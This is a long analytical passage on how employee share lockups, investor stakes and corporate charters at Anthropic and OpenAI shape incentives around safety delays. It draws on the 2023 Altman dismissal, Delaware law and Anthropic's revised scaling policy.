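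CoreWeave's business kept growing after the fall. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent from a year earlier. The company's interest bill was $846 million, or 23 percent of that revenue. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, reports that customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow, and that it expected another $9 billion in advances. When lenders become nervous, customers may have to finance their suppliers, and a developer that pays early for computing power has less cash to get through a delay.

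### Why a partner may accept a delay

A partner that owns shares in several developers may lose little when one of them slows down. If a delay moved $20 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, an investor with 5 percent of Anthropic would lose $1 billion, but would gain it back if it also owned 5 percent of OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both companies. Many large funds will also invest in both, which is why Axios thought the listings were unlikely to produce a single winner among AI companies.

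Google might gain from a delay at Anthropic, because customers who leave may switch to Gemini. If Google owned the full 14.99 percent of Anthropic and Anthropic lost $100 billion of value, Google's stake would lose about $15 billion. Google would still gain overall if more than 15 percent of the lost value moved to Gemini.

The same investors might oppose a slowdown across the whole industry. Nvidia has little reason to care which developer buys its chips, but it would sell fewer if all of them expanded more slowly. Partners could therefore tolerate a delay by one company but lobby against federal limits like those Amodei has proposed.

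Scarce computing power also makes a delay cheaper, because someone else will usually want the capacity a developer does not need. On the podcast, the investor Ben Horowitz said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told him the shortage would last at least until the end of 2028. In the 90-day example, suppose a fifth of the $17.2 billion of computing power stood idle and Anthropic's suppliers let it rent that out at 80 percent of the price. Anthropic would recover about $2.8 billion, more than half of the revenue it lost.

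Horowitz also gave an example of how quickly a shortage can end. In 1999 his early cloud company, Loudcloud, had to sign three-year contracts for internet bandwidth, which then cost $15 per megabit. By 2001 the price was 50 cents. A similar fall would put a developer that counted on renting out spare capacity in serious trouble, along with its suppliers' lenders.

Partners also have reasons to want developers to be careful. Amazon and Google sell Claude to their cloud customers, who might blame Amazon or Google if Claude damaged their systems. As a shareholder, Amazon would lose about $24 billion if an accident cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent. That is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over two years, and about four times what Amazon's stake would lose if a 90-day delay held up all of Anthropic's business.

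## Employee shares, vesting and lockups

An engineer at Anthropic may have most of their savings in the company's shares, and may also have to advise on whether a model is safe enough to release. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, by comparison, is a small part of Amazon's business. A developer can't easily replace its researchers, so their reaction to a decision can matter more than that of a much larger outside shareholder.

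### How shares tie staff to the valuation

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. Employees come to own these shares by staying for a set time, a process called vesting. At many technology companies the shares vest over four years, and anyone who leaves in the first year gets none of them.

A private company can usually stop staff from selling their shares, but it may organise a tender offer, in which they can sell some of their vested shares at a set price. In Anthropic's first tender offer, in 2025, employees who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares at $56.09 each, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. Each could sell at most $2 million worth, which limited only those with more than $10 million in shares. Even employees who sold the maximum kept at least four fifths of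 their shares, whose value still depended on the company's valuation.

After an IPO, a lockup bars insiders from selling their shares for a set time, traditionally about 180 days, so that they don't flood the market. Some shareholders sign a lockup agreement with the banks that run the offering, and others accept a similar "market standoff" clause when they receive their shares. In the law firm Cooley's model prospectus text, *Shares eligible for future sale*, sales are also subject to the company's insider trading policy, which still applies after the lockup ends.

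Suppose an engineer has 20,000 vested shares at the IPO, sells 2,000 on the first day at $100 each and must keep the other 18,000, worth $1.8 million, until the lockup ends. The company then announces a long delay, and the price falls 20 percent to $80. The engineer loses $360,000 on paper and cannot sell to avoid a further fall. The loss disappears if the price is back at $100 when the lockup ends, but becomes permanent if the price is still $80 and the engineer sells.

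If the lockup had ended and the engineer had sold 12,000 more shares at $100 before the announcement, the same fall would cost $120,000 on the remaining 6,000 shares. An engineer who had chosen to keep all 18,000 would still lose $360,000. A lockup therefore increases what many employees can lose from a delay. It also makes the share price on the day it ends very important to anyone who plans to sell as soon as possible.

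Unvested shares lose value too. If the engineer has another 20,000 shares left to vest, their value drops from $2 million to $1.6 million, so the engineer has less reason to stay.

A fall of 20 percent is much larger than a short delay should cause. A six-week delay would reduce the value of the 18,000 locked shares by about $20,700, using the earlier estimate of 1.15 percent. Employees are far more exposed to ordinary price movements. Anthropic's shares rose from a close of $82.79 on 25 November to $111.78 on 2 December, according to Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (roughly, "Five numbers to read before Anthropic's lockup ends"). That rise would have added about $520,000 to the same holding. Falls can be just as large. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points out that the chipmaker's shares dropped sharply in the six months after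 its IPO, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

### When Anthropic's insiders can sell

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares in its IPO, and existing holders sold 23.6 million (Anthropic, 2026). Those holders were the seven founders, who received about $280 million each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The banks then bought another 147 million new shares. The whole offering came to about 8.4 percent of outstanding shares, or less if shares promised to staff are included.

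Lockup and standoff agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some Anthropic has not yet issued, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). They bind both current and former employees. The table combines MarketWatch's release dates and share numbers with Novaknown's account of who can sell.

| Date | Shares that insiders may sell | Who can sell |
|---|---|---|
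| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million | Staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders |
| 15 December | Up to 303 million | Larger holders |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million | Larger holders |
| 19 January | Up to 353 million | Larger holders |
| 2 February | Up to 353 million | Larger holders |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | Several groups, including staff, who may sell another 35 percent |
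| About 180 days after the listing | 29 percent of the founders' shares, or about 480 million | Founders |

Insiders can sell more of their shares after each later earnings report, until none remain locked. Staff could sell up to 10 percent of the group's locked shares on the first day, with other caps and conditions on later dates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). At some companies, a lockup ends early if the share price stays well above the offer price, which gives insiders a direct reason to fear bad news. Published accounts of Anthropic's terms mention releases tied to dates and earnings reports, but no such price trigger.

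The most important date for staff comes after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, probably by the end of March. Another 35 percent of the group's holding is then due to be released from lockup. If 315 million shares were 10 percent of that holding, 35 percent is about 1.1 billion shares, worth more than $120 billion at the price on 2 December. If the price fell 1.15 percent just before the release and everyone sold, the group would receive about $1.4 billion less.

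Nobody has reported that Anthropic timed a safety decision around these dates, so any conflict has to be inferred from the calendar. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start training its next model or extend the delay, and larger holders can sell more shares on 5 and 19 January. In the weeks before staff can sell, it may also be deciding whether its misuse filters are good enough to resume general releases. Some employees might then prefer a release before the results and a delay after them.

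Lockup release dates could also encourage managers to announce an important delay sooner, because insiders who know about it cannot lawfully sell until the news is public. Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, two weeks before the first release for larger holders. That timing doesn't suggest that the company was protecting their sale price.

In August, Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees to sell shares through trading plans they set up in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such a plan fixes the dates or prices of future sales before the employee learns any inside information. This makes it harder for employees to sell ahead of a delay, but they would still have a reason to oppose one because it could lower the price they receive.

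The releases will also make Anthropic's share price harder to interpret. If the company extends its delay in the same week that insiders sell hundreds of millions of shares, a fall in the price may have little to do with safety. Index buying may also have contributed to the 15.9 percent rise on 30 November, after the training delay. Novaknown reported that the index company MSCI would add Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which would force funds that track them to buy the shares.

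### Do vesting dates change decisions?

The best evidence comes from research on chief executives. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) measured how much of each chief executive's stock and options was due to vest in a given quarter. Executives tend to sell shares once the shares vest, so those with a lot vesting soon have more reason to care about the current share price.

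Comparing executives who sell shares with those who do not would prove little, because an executive may sell after learning that the company has poor prospects, and such a company would invest less anyway. Vesting dates avoid much of this problem. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) explains that they depend on grants the company made several years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to determine them.

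When the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, annualised growth in research and net capital spending was lower by 0.2 percent of the company's total assets, or about $20 million for a company with $10 billion in assets. The 0.2 percent difference equals 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. Analysts also raised their forecasts in those quarters, and companies gave more favourable earnings guidance.

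The personal gain looks small, since the average chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock in such a quarter. Even a 10 percent higher price would have added only about $14,000 to the proceeds of those extra sales. Executives may respond to modest incentives, or something else may explain part of the result, such as a board timing shares to vest when it expects a large investment programme to end.

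Lower investment is not always bad for a company, since some projects waste money. But in the later study, Edmans and his co-authors found that companies bought back more shares and announced more acquisitions when a lot of stock was vesting, and that those companies' shares did poorly over the following years. The poor returns make it less likely that the executives were acting in shareholders' long-term interests.

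These results may not apply to researchers. A chief executive can try to raise the share price by cutting a budget or talking up next quarter's earnings, but a single researcher can do little to move it. Researchers may also care more about their work or their colleagues' respect than about a few thousand dollars. But each executive in the study had a personal vesting schedule, while thousands of a newly listed company's employees may become free to sell on the same day, and together they can put pressure on managers even if none could alone.

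The study applies more directly to the executives who decide on delays. Amodei and the other founders cannot sell again until about May 2027, so a brief fall in the share price in December would not reduce what they receive when they sell. Other officers can sell some of their shares sooner.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff helped reverse a decision that the board had full legal power to make. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. Employees held units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and many were about to sell some in a tender offer. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation when investors bought in that spring.

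On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he quit the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

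The tender offer was now in doubt. Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and some considered suing the board. The investors had no power to vote the directors out. Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. A Microsoft executive later said the company would match their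 pay.

If most of the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with valuable models but few people to run or improve them. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left. The tender offer went ahead early in 2024 at a reported valuation of at least $80 billion.

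### Was the dismissal a safety decision?

The directors had some safety concerns. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A month before the dismissal, she also co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back an early version of Claude. Altman objected to the paper, and both sides say it worsened their relationship. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

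But the board did not delay or withdraw a model when it dismissed Altman. Shear said that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board commissioned the investigation but did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached that conclusion.

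The evidence fits a dispute about honesty better than a safety-motivated decision. Honesty and safety are connected, because a board cannot supervise safety if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it about testing. But the crisis does not show how employees would respond if a trusted chief executive delayed a model and explained why.

It is also hard to tell how much money influenced the staff. The tender offer gave them a strong financial reason to want Altman back quickly, since investors might have withdrawn or offered much less without him. Their units could have become nearly worthless if the company had lost most of its researchers.

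But employees had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation. Some may have signed because their colleagues could see who had not. Signers were also threatening to leave the company whose units they owned, which made little sense as a way to protect the units' value unless they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to compensate them.

Comparing employees who had a lot to sell with new ones who had nothing would help separate these motives. But about nine in ten signed, so the two groups can't have differed much unless the few who did not sign were nearly all new. Money probably strengthened the revolt, and Microsoft's offer reduced the risk of joining it, but neither is needed to explain why staff supported a popular leader against directors who would not give their reasons.

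### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee normally keeps vested shares after leaving. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested units, which for many were worth far more than their annual salaries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Most people who disagreed with the company would have found that very hard to do, and outsiders could not know who had stayed silent to keep their equity.

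Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

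OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff by excluding them from tender offers. Units they can't sell any other way are worth little to someone who needs cash, even if the company never cancels them. After complaints, OpenAI said former employees could take part on the same terms as current ones.

The agreements are clearer evidence than the November crisis that a developer can use shares to discourage criticism, because their terms named both the behaviour OpenAI wanted to prevent and the property critics could lose. A stock market listing weakens this control, since former employees can sell vested shares on the exchange without the company's permission once the lockup ends.

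### Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, before he owned any of its shares. He had worked there for four months, and new employees' first shares vest after six months, according to *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

His warning is more credible because he gave up shares by leaving when he did. He could have waited two months, collected them and then published the same message. But he still had some wealth in AI developers, because he owned a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked for years and presumably left with vested stock.

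Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it might, because people "under pressure to race" have to cut corners. His case shows that unvested shares do not stop everyone from leaving. It does not show how many employees with similar doubts stayed for the money, since they have no reason to tell anyone.

### When shares make caution easier

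Cash from share sales can make it easier for employees to object. An employee with $2 million in shares that nobody can buy may still depend on a salary to pay the rent. Selling $500,000 of them would cover living expenses for years and make resigning less risky. The 10 percent that Anthropic's staff could sell on the first day may therefore have given some of them more freedom to criticise the company.

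The same money may also weaken safety work inside the company. If the most worried researchers can afford to leave, those who remain may be less inclined to object. The research on IPOs described earlier found that important inventors became more likely to leave after their company went public. Safety researchers might do the same, although nobody has measured this at an AI developer.

Holding shares for a long time can also make an employee more patient. Suppose a six-week delay costs 1.15 percent of the company's value but lowers the chance of ruin by 2 percentage points, and investors notice only the cost. An employee who is about to sell $1.8 million of shares loses $20,700. One who has to keep the same shares for years can expect to gain about $15,300, because the lower risk of losing everything is worth $36,000. A long lockup would give the first employee the same incentive as the second,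 but only if it lasted beyond the period of danger. A lockup that ended a few weeks after the announcement would make the employee less patient.

Employees may also want caution for reasons unrelated to their shares, since a disaster could harm them and their families. Anthropic also gives employees other than the founders some formal say, through a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. These shares pay nothing, so an employee's vote does not depend on how much stock they have been able to keep.

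The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth complicate their incentives. Huamani reports that all seven intend to donate 80 percent of their shares, though the pledge is voluntary. Each still holds about 237 million shares, worth about $26.5 billion at the 2 December price. A 1.15 percent fall in the share price would reduce that value by about $305 million. If a founder keeps the pledge, charities would bear $244 million of the loss and the founder $61 million.

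The pledge could make the founders care more about the share price, although one view is that it makes caution easier because they have less to lose personally. People with billions of dollars have little use for another hundred million of their own, but a donor may believe that every extra million will save lives. Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate. If it gives one share for each of theirs, an employee who pledges 1,000 shares has a reason to care about the value of 2,000, and some of that money may be meant for AI safety research.

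## Legal structures that limit shareholder pressure

Shareholders who dislike a safety delay can sell their shares, or they can try to stop the delay by suing the directors or voting them out. Both are difficult at any large American company, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made them harder by writing extra barriers into their charters.

### What directors owe shareholders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. In an ordinary company, directors must inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own (the duty of loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that informed directors with no personal stake in a decision acted properly, and do not judge whether the decision was wise. If a board delays a model because its researchers fear a disastrous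 accident, a shareholder lawsuit over the delay is therefore unlikely to succeed, even if the delay costs the company billions.

Directors face legal trouble if they openly reject shareholders' financial interests. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's controllers had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. They had defended it as a way to protect the site's culture of public service. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy of forgoing its value to shareholders. An AI developer organized as an ordinary for-profit company should therefore justify a safety delay as good for shareholders in the long run, which is usually easy because accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

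Delaware courts can also hold directors liable for too little caution. In 2019 they let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, for having no board system to monitor food safety. A similar suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement.

In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Directors can openly accept a lower share price to protect outsiders, which the Craigslist ruling makes risky for an ordinary board. But they don't have to put safety first. A board that released a dangerous model because it expected great medical benefits could claim to have balanced all three, and courts would probably defer to it.

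The rules on who can sue favour shareholders over everyone else. In an ordinary company, a shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf, usually after asking the board to act or showing that asking would be pointless. Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's price on 2 December, about 17,900 shares would be enough. At OpenAI, which is private, 2 percent is worth about $25 billion. People an AI system might harm cannot enforce the duty, though they can sue for injuries.

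ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic nears its listing"), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes public benefit status as protection from lawsuits by angry investors. It is more accurate to say that investors can sue but would probably lose, as they would at most ordinary companies.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits. The table draws on the prospectus and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

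| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

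The founders' single Class F share decides almost every shareholder vote, including elections for the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing new shares cannot dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away most of their other stock. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A holders' votes would usually not change the result.

Public shareholders could still decide a vote if the founders disagreed. If no majority of the founders can agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders would need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors they elect.

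The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust to make directors weigh the public interest when a decision's consequences reach far beyond the company. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

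The trustees influence Anthropic's daily management and strategy mainly by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) (roughly, "Who really has a say at Anthropic before its IPO") overstates the trust's ordinary powers by describing it as able to stop company decisions.

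Even the trust's majority on the board, four seats out of seven, is not fully secure. For one of those four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice of director, or its removal of a director without cause, and let employees decide by a vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore freely fill three seats, the founders have three, and employees could decide who fills the seventh in a serious dispute.

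One of the trust's seats was also vacant in October, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing. If that rule survived the listing, the founders could win a tied vote until the trust filled the seat.

### A disputed delay at Anthropic

If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to hold back a finished model for three months and several large investors objected, the decision would not need a shareholder vote. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate.

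On paper, the structure protects a cautious chief executive from shareholders very well. If investors propose a resolution against the delay, the founders can defeat it even if every other shareholder supports it. Investors cannot vote on the trust's directors, and the founders can outvote them on the other three. Investors can sue, but they would have to show that the directors were badly informed, had a conflict of interest or made a choice that no sensible person would approve. Otherwise, they can only sell their shares and refuse to buy new ones.

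Anthropic's legal structure gives much less help to staff who want a delay that the chief executive opposes. Before each release, a specialist team examines whether the model could assist cyberattackers, and the company can delay or restrict the model based on the team's findings. But if Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider the plans adequate, they can normally go ahead.

As an exception, according to Sharma, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. Either could then block the plan. This is the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use, but the rule applies only if someone recognises that the case depends on it.

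In other cases, worried staff could go to the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were both trust appointees. The full board has general authority over the company and could order a delay. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such release decisions. With three directors on each side, a motion to delay might also fail.

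If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace those they had chosen, but a release might happen long before they found replacements. The board could also dismiss Amodei, but staff and investors might refuse to accept the decision, as they did in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and the decision was reversed.

Outside shareholders would struggle to force the trust to do its job. An investor or group may sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power continuously for a year, and must keep that much throughout the case. This calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. A stake that size would probably cost more than $100 billion, and anyone who bought shares in the IPO could not qualify until November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company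 can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog analysis, suggested that shareholders' real power over the trust probably lay in enforcement terms the company had not published. The terms in the prospectus largely exclude public shareholders from enforcement. This stops impatient investors from harassing the trustees, but also stops safety-minded investors from acting if the trustees become passive.

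### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of it. The foundation also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them. (OpenAI calls these shares Class N, the name Anthropic gives to shares with almost no votes.)

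OpenAI's restructuring needed the acceptance of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and used that position to negotiate conditions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, notes that the original proposal would have created a separate nonprofit for philanthropy with no explicit link to AI safety.

The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance money against safety. The condition binds OpenAI's directors at least on matters they recognise as safety questions, but they could still argue that a release date is a commercial matter.

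The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even when the model passes the company's risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the conditions meant to keep the committee independent. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

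Suppose some OpenAI researchers distrust a finished model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If they approve it, the committee can still stop the release. Investors cannot vote out the committee or the company's directors. If investors sue over the lost revenue, the directors can reply that the charter forbade them to consider it.

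OpenAI's committee therefore has a clearer power to stop a release than any body at Anthropic outside management. It still has to learn about the danger in time and be willing to act. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions require these directors to receive annual training on their separate duties, and the foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

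Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation also has money at stake. Its 26 percent of OpenAI is worth about $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a 1.15 percent fall would cost the foundation $3.7 billion that it could have given away.

The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly unfair, since its board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but the outcome does little to refute him. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, was more positive about two of the conditions: the rule about considering only the mission and the committee's power to halt releases.

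OpenAI also has outside enforcers that Anthropic lacks. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. These elected officials may lose interest or come under political pressure, but they don't lose money when a model is late. They also watch the rules on who controls the company more closely than individual releases, so they would probably learn of a disputed launch after it had happened.

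### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Founders can also resist shareholders without a trust or a foundation. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, hold shares with ten votes each, so they have a majority of the votes despite owning far less than half of either company. Elon Musk controls SpaceX through a similar arrangement.

Investors have largely accepted unequal voting rights. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in Lichtenberg's article, 41 percent of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal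 votes may not have caused the difference, because the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on them. But the figures give founders little reason to fear that investors will refuse to buy.

Founder control shields reckless decisions from shareholders as well as cautious ones. Meta's other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg if he wanted to delay a dangerous model for a year, or if he wanted to release it without testing. Shareholder pressure might even help in the second case, since shareholders would lose money in a disaster. Anthropic reduces this danger by dividing power among seven founders and letting the trust choose most of the board. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no comparable outside body that chooses their directors.

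Founders who control the votes still respond to the share price. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes, so investors could not remove him when he spent heavily on virtual reality in 2022 despite their complaints. But after Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day that October, the company cut 11,000 jobs within two weeks. Meta paid many of its remaining employees partly in shares, so the price still mattered despite Zuckerberg's control.

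### Why these structures may weaken

Meta's experience fits a wider argument made by Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School. After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, he argued that even inventive corporate structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. Even if a company's charter denies investors a vote, they can still withhold money, and researchers can still refuse to work there.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to AI developers. Hart and Zingales used "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to slide towards profit even when many of their owners also care about other things. At an AI developer, the people who supply scarce capital and talent may have the most influence, because the company cannot easily replace them.

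Over a few years, market pressure can change a board's decisions even if the charter stays the same and nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a board favours a six-month delay, but investors about to provide $20 billion say they would wait to see what happens before investing, and several leading researchers have offers from rivals. The board settles for two months. When a seat next becomes vacant, the directors choose someone who gets on well with investors, and that person never proposes a six-month delay.

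The 2023 staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI supports part of the argument. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. When that board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever.

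Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, thinks the Ben & Jerry's board had too much freedom to damage its owner, Unilever. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," he told Fortune. But Unilever got around the board in 2022 by selling the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to its local licensee. The board caused trouble for Unilever for a year but didn't stop it, which fits the drift argument better than Fried's complaint.

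There are good replies to this argument. Staff can push for caution as well as profit, and researchers who joined Anthropic because of its mission might leave if it became careless. Staff who rebelled against an unexplained dismissal might also accept a delay if the board published its reasons. Investors also have less influence over a company that already has enough capital. Anthropic had about $213 billion after its listing, and it keeps that money when shareholders sell their shares. Formal rights mattered even at OpenAI, where public officials kept the nonprofit in control.

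Drift seems most likely where a structure depends on the character of a few people. Frazier called the selection of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now pick their own successors, so a small change in outlook could last. Drift should also be faster at a company that needs money soon, and in December 2026 OpenAI fits that description more than Anthropic does.

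### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, people compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company this way.

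In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise not to release models without guaranteed safeguards. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

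Anthropic's explanation centered on competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while its rivals pushed ahead. Anthropic also cited the lack of government regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

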